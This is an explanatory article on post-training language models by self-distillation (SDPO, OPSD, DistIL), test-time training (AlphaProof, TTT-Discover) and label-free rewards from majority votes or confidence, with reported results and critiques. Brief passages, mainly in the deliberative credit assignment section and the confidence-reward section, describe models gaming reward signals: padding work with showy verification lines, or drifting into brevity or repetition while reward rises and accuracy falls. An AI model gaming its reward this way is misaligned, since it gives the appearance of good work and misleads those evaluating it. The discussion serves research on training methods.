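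Software can check work more reliably. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, but someone has to write the proof in its formal language first. Unit tests and search results can also expose mistakes that a model would miss when rereading its own work. Tayal and colleagues point out that such checks are slow, exist only in some fields and don't always reveal the cause of a failure. For example, a test may correctly show that a program returned 6 instead of 12, but the model may still change the wrong line.

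## Turning written feedback into credit for each token

When a program crashes, the error message often gives the line that failed and the reason. GRPO discards this information and gives the whole attempt a reward of 0. Training on the message requires a way to turn it into a number for each token. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) proposed one in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. In their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the model rescores its own attempt with the feedback in its context, and the change in each token's probability becomes that token's credit or blame. SDPO beat GRPO in their experiments. Later studies found that its coding gains did not carry over to new problems, and that a closely related method made reasoning models worse.

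### How SDPO works

SDPO is a form of on-policy distillation, the method DeepSeek used to combine V4's specialists into one model. A student model writes an attempt, then learns to match the next-token probabilities that a teacher model, normally a stronger one, assigns along that attempt.

SDPO uses the same model in both roles. The student receives a question $x$ and writes an attempt $o$. The teacher is the same model with the feedback $f$ added to its prompt. Researchers call such extra information, which the teacher has and the student lacks, privileged context. The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It runs over the student's attempt and gives its probabilities at every position. The loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, added up over the attempt:

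$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, o_{<t})\big).$$

The software treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed when it computes the gradient. Otherwise training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

The resulting update is a policy gradient with a separate advantage for every possible next token $a$:

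$$A_t(a) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, f, o_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, o_{<t})}.$$

The advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

In one example, Hübotter and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second argument, so the corrected version is `range(1, n)`. With the feedback in context, the model's token probabilities changed mainly where the code sets the end of the range, although the feedback included neither the location of the problem nor the corrected code.

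The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the student has written `range(1, n` and gives the plus sign a probability of 0.60, the closing bracket 0.35 and everything else 0.05. With the feedback in context, these probabilities become 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. The plus sign gets an advantage of ln(0.02/0.60), or about −3.4, and the closing bracket gets ln(0.95/0.35), or about +1.0. A word such as `return`, whose probability hasn't changed, gets zero. GRPO would give every token in the failed attempt the same negative advantage, and no credit to the closing bracket, because the student didn't write it there.

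In practice, SDPO calculates separate advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position and groups the rest. The extra computation takes fairly little time because a model can score all the tokens of a finished text in parallel, while it has to write them one at a time.

Training worked better with a stable teacher. When the teacher always used the student's latest weights, accuracy on coding problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. With a teacher frozen at the start of training, accuracy reached 48.8%. Teachers that followed the student slowly did slightly better, with 49.3% for a running average of the student's weights and 50.6% for a mixture that stayed close to the original weights. The student also became more accurate than the original teacher had been with the feedback in context, so SDPO does more than teach the model to do without feedback what it could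 already do with it.

### What the feedback contains

On coding problems, the environment's feedback can include an error message or a failed test. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, SDPO also puts that program in the teacher's context. Hübotter and colleagues found that students reached 39.9% with the environment's feedback alone, 42.6% with the model's own successful programs alone, and 48.3% with both. Also including the failed attempt in the teacher's prompt lowered this to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to stay close to that attempt.

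Error messages are much less useful when the model never succeeds. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave SDPO only one attempt per problem, so it had no successful attempt to learn from, and performance fell substantially. A failed test shows that a program is wrong but often not which decision made it wrong. Their method, RESD, has the model write a diagnosis of each failure before acting as the teacher. The model also keeps a "playbook" of recurring lessons and deletes entries that mislead at least as often as they help.

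One task was to write programs that check a tape for a pattern, using a language designed for the task. On 132 problems that the model hadn't trained on, average accuracy was 35.8% with RESD and 0.6% with a version of SDPO that also trained on successes. This suggests that the quality of the explanation matters more than having the feedback in context, at least when successes are rare.

### Coding results and the test on new problems

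Hübotter and colleagues' main coding test used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

Averaging SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so that every token got the same number as in GRPO, still beat GRPO but did worse than keeping a separate advantage for each token. This suggests that the richer feedback and the finer credit assignment both helped. SDPO's lead over GRPO was larger on bigger models, but it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, probably because a weak model can't make much use of the feedback. Mixing the two methods' advantages helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the stronger ones.

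However, the SDPO experiment trained and tested on the same problems, using half of each problem's test cases for training and all of them for evaluation. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, instead split the problems into two equal groups, trained on one and tested on the other. The table shows the change in accuracy on the new problems after 200 training steps, in percentage points, averaged over four runs.

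| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

On the training problems, SDPO still gained 17 to 18 points, even on held-out test cases. A program that passes half the tests for a problem usually passes the rest, so the original evaluation couldn't detect this kind of overfitting. Qwen3-14B also wrote fewer distinct programs per problem after SDPO than after GRPO, which is another sign of memorization.

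Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced SDPO's early lead on the training problems. SDPO was ahead at 80 steps, when Hübotter and colleagues had compared the methods, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160 steps. The result of 48.8% against 41.2% is therefore good evidence that SDPO learns a fixed set of problems faster, but not that it makes a model better at programming.

### Science, tool use and forgetting

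The science and tool-use experiments did use separate test questions. These tasks provided no written feedback, so SDPO used successful attempts as the privileged context for failed ones. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% across four sciences and one tool-use task, with two models. The biggest difference was in chemistry with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, where SDPO reached 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO did better in biology with both models.

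SDPO's responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, the GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong answer, while the SDPO-trained model chose the right one in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that much of GRPO's extra text was circular or superficial. The accuracy scores support this conclusion for these multiple-choice questions, but harder problems may need more of the rechecking that SDPO removed.

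To measure forgetting, they tested the coding-trained models on instruction following, chat, creative writing and general knowledge. The average score was 43.5% before training, 42.4% after SDPO, 41.8% after GRPO and 41.4% after fine-tuning on successful answers written by the teacher. SDPO therefore caused slightly less forgetting than GRPO in this test, by 0.6 points.

Adhinarta and colleagues found much larger losses when they trained Qwen3-8B on one science or tool-use task and tested it on the other four. After training on any of the sciences, average accuracy on the other tasks fell by 7.1 to 16.6 points with SDPO but rose by 0.9 to 1.6 points with GRPO. After training on tool use, it rose by 0.9 points with SDPO and fell by 2.1 points with GRPO. SDPO's good result on forgetting evidently depends on what the model trains on and which abilities the researchers test afterwards.

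### Updating on one hard question

Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO for test-time training, updating the model repeatedly on a single coding question. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn from error messages before any attempt succeeds.

On the nine hardest questions, Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of success in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time. Independent attempts by the unchanged model succeeded 41.5% of the time, and a long conversation that kept as much feedback as would fit in context succeeded 35.6% of the time. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as either alternative to reach a 22% chance of success. On 19 hard questions, it found a solution 78% of the time, compared with 72.3% for independent attempts and 68.4% for the conversation.

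The original model never solved most of these questions, even with one round of feedback in its context, so the gain came from many small updates. On one question, only SDPO succeeded, after 321 attempts.

This result is promising but rests on few questions. The researchers kept only questions that at least one method had solved, so the question that only SDPO solved was included because SDPO solved it. The hardest group has only nine questions, so that question could account for up to 11 points of SDPO's average, nearly the whole difference between SDPO and independent attempts. Memorization matters less here than in the main coding test because the aim is to solve the one question at hand.

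### When the teacher has the full solution

A closely related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), puts a complete reference solution in the teacher's context. A variant called SDFT uses demonstrations to teach a model new tasks. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) applied OPSD to five models that already wrote long chains of thought. After training on 15,000 mathematics problems, all five did worse on a test of 90 problems from three recent contests, with 16 attempts at each problem.

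| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

Kaur and colleagues trained each model three times, and all 15 runs scored lower after training than before, though OLMo's decline was small enough to be due to chance. The decline appeared when the models were allowed to think at length. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, but with a limit of about 38,000, they gained much less from the extra length than the originals did. After training, the average response fell from 19,395 tokens to 15,391.

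The token scores suggest a reason. Kaur and colleagues took attempts by a student model, Qwen3-1.7B, and scored them with a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, once with answer information in the teacher's context and once without. Without it, the teacher tended to give words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe" a higher probability than the student had, so training would encourage them, but with it their scores turned negative. In one attempt with a wrong final answer, "But" and "wait" in the phrase "But wait" scored −1.96 and −4.97. In another that reached the right answer, "but" scored −12.70, meaning the teacher gave it about 1/330,000 of the student's probability.

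A teacher with the solution tends not to favour "wait", even after a mistake, because its probabilities describe how the text would continue if its writer had the solution too, and such a writer rarely needs to stop and reconsider. The student, which has to work without the solution, then learns the confident style but not the knowledge that justified it.

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in wrong attempts by Qwen3-8B. A frozen teacher with access to the solution assigned a probability of 94.5% to stopping where the student had stopped with a wrong answer, but only 22.0% to words such as "Wait" where the student had written them.

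### Isolating the cause

Training on the model's own attempts doesn't by itself lower accuracy. When Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B without seeing the solution, the student's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the teacher saw the solution, the student's accuracy fell to 35.0%. Both runs limited training attempts to 4,096 tokens, so this limit can't explain the difference. The student's use of "wait" fell from 3.85 to 2.54 per thousand tokens when the teacher saw the solution, but barely changed when it didn't.

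Giving the teacher less privileged context, only the final answer instead of the whole solution, did less damage. The damage also depended on the kind of text the student wrote during training. Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode. Qwen3-4B's accuracy with thinking on stayed at 59.0% after training with thinking off, but fell to 53.2% after training with thinking on.

These controls are strong evidence that giving the teacher the solution can damage long reasoning, but they don't prove that losing "wait" and similar words causes the drop in accuracy. When Kaur and colleagues used a teacher without the solution and trained only on such words, accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 38.6% when they trained on an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. The words may just mark some of the places where reasoning could change direction. The teacher with the solution also had fewer such places,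 meaning positions where no single next token was clearly the most likely.

SDPO's error messages are a kind of privileged context that Kaur and colleagues didn't test. A message such as "division by zero" reveals a fault without supplying the rest of the solution. But SDPO also gives the teacher a successful attempt when it has one, and in the science experiments that was the only privileged context. The shorter answers and missing "Waits" in those experiments may come partly from the same effect, which could help on a multiple-choice question and hurt on a long proof or calculation.

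OPSD can appear to work even when the solution contributes little. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested combinations of thinking modes and found the largest lasting gains when the teacher had thinking on and the student had it off. These gains appeared with or without the solution in the teacher's context. The paper calls this transfer of skill from one of the model's modes to another "reasoning arbitrage". Adhinarta and colleagues independently found that the reference solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities in this set-up.

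### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

Self-distillation would agree with reinforcement learning if the teacher's probability for each complete attempt were the student's probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the total is one, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The log-ratio between teacher and student would then be $R/\beta$ minus a constant. This is a scaled reward with a baseline subtracted, so the update would follow the policy gradient. Adhinarta and colleagues proved this and then checked whether real self-teachers came close to this ideal. On Qwen3 models, the updates from SDPO and OPSD matched the policy gradient on new problems less well than GRPO's did, and often pointed away from it.

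In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) proved that an update towards a better teacher can lower the student's expected reward. Their example has three possible answers. The table's first two probability columns come from the paper, and the last two follow from its formulas with a step size of 0.1.

| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After a reverse-KL step | After a DistIL step |
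|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
| Expected reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

Reverse KL is the divergence in SDPO's loss. The idealised update, known as a natural gradient step, changes each probability in proportion to how far the answer's advantage is above or below the average:

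$$\pi'(a) = \pi(a) + \eta\,\pi(a)\,\big[A(a) - \bar{A}\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar{A}$ is the average advantage under the student. The mediocre answer's advantage is ln(0.05/0.45) = −2.20. This pulls the average down to −0.77. The bad answer's advantage is only +0.26, but it is now well above the average. Since the student already gives the bad answer half the probability, it receives most of what the mediocre answer loses. The expected reward falls even though the teacher is better than the student.

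Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, DistIL, replaces the reverse KL divergence with the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_a \pi_T(a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Its idealised step moves every probability the same fraction of the way towards the teacher's:

$$\pi'(a) = \pi(a) + \eta\,\big[\pi_T(a) - \pi(a)\big].$$

In the example, the bad answer still becomes slightly more likely, because the teacher gives it more probability than the student does, but the expected reward rises by a tenth of the gap between the two models. The proof assumes that the teacher is better on average, that the steps are small, that the weights can produce this change in probabilities, and that the update doesn't alter which partial attempts the student reaches. The first assumption fails if the feedback is misleading, and the proof doesn't show that the teacher is suited to a student that has to work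 without the teacher's privileged context.

If the teacher in this example never changed, repeated small steps would eventually bring the student to the teacher's probabilities with either loss, so reverse KL's failure would be temporary. It still matters in real training because runs are short, the teacher often changes, and each update affects many questions at once.

DistIL also changes how early tokens get credit. SDPO's usual update treats the text so far as fixed, so if an early token leads to a passage where the student and teacher assign tokens very different probabilities, SDPO corrects the passage but not the early token. DistIL adds the later disagreement to the early token's update, much as Yao and colleagues' GRPO variant counts the divergence that follows a token.

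Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step problem in which the full update reaches an expected reward of 2/5 while the local update stays at 1/3. The example shows only that the local update can do worse. The full update steers the student away from the choice that leads to disagreement, and in this example one of the other choices earns the reward. If the avoided choice earned the reward, the full update would end at 1/5 and the local update would do better.

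DistIL averaged 76.1% on the science tasks with Qwen3-8B, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 48.2%, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. The LiveCodeBench test followed SDPO's set-up, so it doesn't show that the gains extend to new problems.

The more interesting test used 738 very hard mathematics problems and gave the teacher reference solutions. GRPO learned nothing from these problems because none of its attempts succeeded. On the 2025 AIME, DistIL raised Qwen3-8B from 66.9% to 71.1%, while SDPO reached 68.3% and OPSD 69.7%. All three methods improved the model, whereas Kaur and colleagues found that training the same model on reference solutions made it worse. The training problems were different, and Agrawal and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps, so their scores may miss a later decline. Their experiment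 supports DistIL over the other two methods in that setting but doesn't settle when it is safe to give the teacher reference solutions.

### Changing the teacher or its context

Several later methods limit or correct the influence of the privileged context. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the full solution with hints that left more work to the student. The best hints improved peak scores on competition mathematics by 1.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. The best kind of hint varied with the model and task. Kaur and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used short hints of this kind to train its Composer 2.5 model.

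*SIPO* (2026) scores each token under two teachers, one given a correct context and the other an incorrect one, and uses the difference between the two scores. If seeing any solution makes "wait" less likely, the effect largely cancels because it appears under both teachers, while tokens that fit only the correct solution still get credit. The method also provides a signal when every attempt fails, and it remained stable on long mathematical reasoning where ordinary self-distillation collapsed.

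Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, kept the solution in the teacher's context but adjusted the teacher's activations. They found directions in the activations associated with reconsidering and with citing a reference. When computing the teacher's probabilities, they strengthened the directions for reconsidering and suppressed those for citing. Suppressing citation addressed another fault of OPSD, in which the student learns to justify steps by citing a solution that isn't in its context. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary OPSD, and both behaviours returned to about the original model's rates.

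Yin and colleagues update the teacher after every step so that it also learns any revision habits the student develops. They also train on shorter rewrites of the student's responses when the rewrites reach the right answer. With the complete method, Qwen3-8B scored 66.0% on four mathematics contests, 35.6 points more than with OPSD. During training, the teacher's average probability for reflection words rose from 32.8% to 77.4% on their test attempts.

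Hübotter and colleagues found that a teacher with the student's latest weights made SDPO training diverge, so it is surprising that constant updates worked here. Yin and colleagues used a different divergence and placed the solution in the teacher's own earlier response rather than in the user's message. Either change may have helped. They also ran both teacher and student with thinking off. Qwen3-8B can already reason at length with thinking on, so some of the large gain may come from recovering an existing skill. The gain also doesn't show that the method would improve a model in its thinking mode.

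*TISD* (2026) changes the attempts that the student learns from. It inserts the token the teacher prefers, and the student continues from there. The student therefore practises what comes after the correction, which it can't do under SDPO because SDPO only rescores the original text. Across three models on LiveCodeBench, TISD's average accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 49.2% for SDPO.

### Deliberative credit assignment

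SDPO's teacher produces scores without explanations. *Deliberative Credit Assignment* proposes that a separate reviewer model reason in words about which steps led to success, though this has not yet been tested in experiments. For the divisor problem, the reviewer might mark factorising the number and adding one to each exponent as useful, and restating the question as irrelevant. Training would then either reward the tokens in the useful steps or use a version of the reasoning with the irrelevant parts removed.

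The reviewer would read only the visible chain of thought. The proposal predicts that this would favour faithful reasoning, in which the text includes the considerations the model's answer depends on. If the text leaves out an important consideration, the reviewer can't credit it, and the model learns less from that attempt. Faithful reasoning would therefore improve faster over many attempts.

A model could get extra credit from the reviewer by adding needless checks or by making mistakes and then correcting them. To counter this, the proposal lets the final result alone determine the total reward, and the reviewer only divides it up. The rewards would have to be scaled to a fixed total, since otherwise a longer list of useful-looking steps would earn more. This would prevent a model from earning reward for a wrong answer, but the model could still learn a showy way of reaching the right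 one. For example, if the reviewer consistently gave too much credit to lines such as "let me verify that", those lines would become more common.

Another difficulty is that a reviewer would need more computation than SDPO's teacher. The teacher needs only one pass over a finished attempt, but the reviewer would have to write an analysis that could be longer than the attempt. The extra computation would be worthwhile only if the reviewer's judgements were much better than the rough credit that GRPO gets from comparing many attempts.

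*InT* (ICLR 2026) tested a narrower version of the idea. Its model looks for an error in its own reasoning, proposes a corrected step, and trains on the correction. This is easier than dividing credit among all the steps, because the model only has to find one mistake and propose a fix.

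## Learning while working on one problem

In SDPO's test-time experiment, a model trained on a single coding question until one of its programs passed. Larger systems now train this way for hours or days on a problem that matters in itself. How well this works depends mostly on where the reward comes from. A proof checker or a timer lets the model learn from real successes. Where no checker exists, researchers have rewarded the model's most common or most confident answer, which strengthens whatever the model already favoured, even if it is wrong.

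### AlphaProof: practice on variants

AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's core as a 3-billion-parameter network that reads the current state of a proof and suggests tactics, commands that each advance the proof by a step. The network also has a value function that estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search uses both outputs to decide which lines of proof to extend. The network's main training covered about 80 million formal statements and took around 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip).

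AlphaProof learns only from successful proofs and disproofs, so it learns nothing from a problem it always fails. Its test-time training gets around this by also training on related problems. A Gemini language model writes variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous statements. It then writes more variants based on the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the trained network tries to prove or disprove the target and its variants, Lean checks each attempt, and the network trains on the attempts that worked. The network repeats this until it proves the target or the budget runs out. The variants don't have to be true, because disproving a false one also provides training data.

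The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two sets: 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and 189 from the Putnam.

| Method and computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

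The last row used 500 TPU-days per IMO problem, or about 129,000 TPU-days in total, more than the main training. This is also a thousand times the largest search budget in the table, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning from that of extra computation. Search gained about 4 points on the IMO set for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, search alone would have reached about 56% with a thousand times more. Its gains may well have shrunk before then, and test-time training did solve problems that extensive search had not, but a search with the same budget would be a better test. The benchmark runs also trained one network on the variants of many target problems at once, so some targets may have benefited from practice on others.

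At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof proved three of them, including one that only five contestants solved, after two to three days of test-time training on each. It solved neither combinatorics problem, which is consistent with its record on past problems, where it solved 20.3% in combinatorics and over 70% in algebra and number theory. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. DeepSeekMath-V2 later achieved a gold-level result with proofs in ordinary language and without weight updates during the contest.

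### TTT-Discover: one record instead of a good average

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on open problems where a program can score any solution. Nobody needs the model afterwards, so the aim is a single solution that beats the best one known, even if every other attempt is bad. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score because people will use the trained model again.

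TTT-Discover keeps a store of past solutions. At each step it picks eight starting points from the store, and the model reasons about each one and writes 64 new versions of it. A program scores all 512 attempts, then TTT-Discover adds the results to the store and updates the model's weights once. A run has 50 steps, or 25,600 attempts, and costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The updates use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones.

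To favour the best attempts, TTT-Discover replaces the expected reward with

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

which gives an attempt with reward $R$ the advantage

$$A = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]} - 1,$$

before a KL penalty. Suppose four attempts score 0, 1, 1 and 2. Subtracting the average gives advantages of −1, 0, 0 and +1, so training leaves the two middling attempts alone. With β = 2, the formula above gives −0.94, −0.58, −0.58 and +2.10. The middling attempts now count as failures, and the best one dominates the update. As β grows, the objective approaches the maximum reward. A large β made training unstable early on, while a small one gave almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny, so the method adjusts β by limiting how far each update could move the policy.

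Starting points come from a rule that balances promise against neglect. Each stored solution $s$ gets the score

$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}.$$

$Q(s)$ is the best result so far from starting at $s$, and $P(s)$ is higher for solutions that rank higher in the store. The count $n(s)$ is how often the search has built on $s$ or its descendants, $T$ is the total number of expansions, and $c$ sets how much to explore. A good solution that the method has rarely tried to improve therefore moves up the list.

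The table compares TTT-Discover with the best earlier results and with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training.

| Task | Best earlier result | Independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
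| TriMul GPU program on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder geometry contest (higher) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder scheduling contest (higher) | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The improvements vary a lot in size. The GPU program takes 15% less time than the best human entry. The geometry program wins by 0.01%, and it started from an existing program that would have placed fifth. On Erdős' problem, the independent attempts also beat the earlier record, so training wasn't necessary to break it. TTT-Discover missed the record on the second inequality, tied the best known results for packing circles in a square, and did not significantly beat the best human on a second GPU task. Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed the single-cell result, warned that a better benchmark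 score may not lead to more biological insight.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on the TriMul task. The best time from independent attempts was 5,352 microseconds. Reusing past solutions without training cut this to 2,061, and adding ordinary reinforcement learning cut it only slightly more, to 1,986. The complete method reached 1,203, but training with the new objective without reuse reached only 5,274. On this task, most of the gain came from building on stored solutions, and changing the weights helped substantially only when the objective favoured the best attempts. These results are one time per variant on a single task, so the proportions could differ elsewhere.

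TTT-Discover needs a reward with many levels. If every attempt at a proof scores 0, the method has no partial success to build on. AlphaProof's variants and SDPO's error messages are two ways to get a signal in that situation. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a later method, Guidance-TTT, that aims instead to reduce the compute needed for training. It trains only a small model that proposes high-level changes, not the much larger one that writes the solutions.

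### Voting in place of an answer key

Many questions have a definite answer but no checker. For these, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question 64 times and the most common answer is treated as correct. Attempts that agree with it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the attempts. The paper applies this method to a whole test set at a time, not to single problems.

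A vote tends to reinforce itself, as He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show mathematically. Let $p$ be the probability of the most common answer and β the weight of the KL penalty (not the β in TTT-Discover). If training continued on one fixed vote until it reached the best policy, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

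This multiplies the answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. In practice, each update makes only part of this change before the next vote. Suppose each round doubles the odds, and the model initially gives one answer 45% of the time and another 30%.

| Rounds of training | Most common answer | Second answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| 3 | 87% | 7% | 6% |
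| 5 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

Accuracy rises from 45% to 96% when the most common answer is right, but falls from 30% to 2% when the second most common answer is right instead. The model's answers become equally consistent in both cases, so their level of agreement doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

Chance can also change which answer wins the vote. The 30% answer would beat the 45% one about 8% of the time with 64 samples and about 31% of the time with eight. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training should allow for this uncertainty, which differs from question to question.

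TTRL nevertheless produced large gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, and its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. Its accuracy fell slightly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After training, the model's average attempt was more accurate than the original model's majority vote. On MATH-500, TTRL did nearly as well as training on the same problems with their true answers.

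Zuo and colleagues explain part of this by what they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on the AIME, the vote was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the wrong answer that won the vote and correctly got 0. But rewards that are mostly correct can still reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is 12, but four of 20 attempts give 6 and the other 16 each give a different wrong answer. Sixteen of the 20 rewards are correct, yet GRPO gives the four attempts ending in 6 an advantage of +2.0 each and the others −0.5, so training encourages only the wrong answer 6.

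Some of the gain from TTRL probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its answers were also longest on the easiest problems, averaging 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072. After TTRL, it averaged 624 tokens on these problems and solved 71.2% of them. A model that does worse on easier problems may be failing to stop or to present its answer properly, and a vote can correct that. On the hardest problems, where missing knowledge matters more, accuracy rose by 16.8 points, compared with 45.4 on the easiest.

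He et al. provide stronger evidence by training a model on 32 problems chosen so that almost all the initial votes were wrong. The votes on those problems stayed wrong, but accuracy on the AIME and another contest improved. The model can't have learned the right answers from wrong labels, so the improvement must have come from a more general change in how it responded.

Several methods try to make votes safer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a positive label only when agreement is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the whole spread of answers, since the right one may be in the minority. Neither can help much if the model strongly and consistently prefers a wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings back an outside check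 by using tools to verify answers, which can overturn a popular mistake.

### Confidence as a reward

Another way to do without an answer key is to reward attempts that the model wrote with high confidence. One such reward is the average log probability of the tokens in an attempt:

$$r(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t}).$$

Suppose the model gave each token a probability of 0.9 in a solution to the divisor problem that ends in the correct answer, 12, and 0.8 in another that ends in 6. The rewards are −0.11 and −0.22, so training favours the correct answer. If the model had been more confident in the solution that ends in 6, rewards calculated the same way would favour the wrong answer.

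He and colleagues tested this reward on 25 MATH problems, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately for 100 rounds. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and its confidence grew. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. As with voting, training on one problem could affect others. Training separately on six problems where the most confident attempts were mostly wrong led the model to solve two problems outside the training data that it had previously got wrong, though this is little help to someone who needs the answer to one particular problem.

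They then trained the same model on about 17,000 problems to see how far such rewards scale. At first, voting matched or beat training with the true answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The same rise and fall occurred with four confidence-based rewards. Changing the training settings almost always delayed the collapse without preventing it. The most stable combination of settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

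The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the token probabilities together, which made the model's answers too brief because the product shrinks with length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 35%, but a hundred give 0.003%. Rewards that averaged confidence over tokens led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and raises the average. Voting and self-certainty, a reward that measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, deteriorated more slowly.

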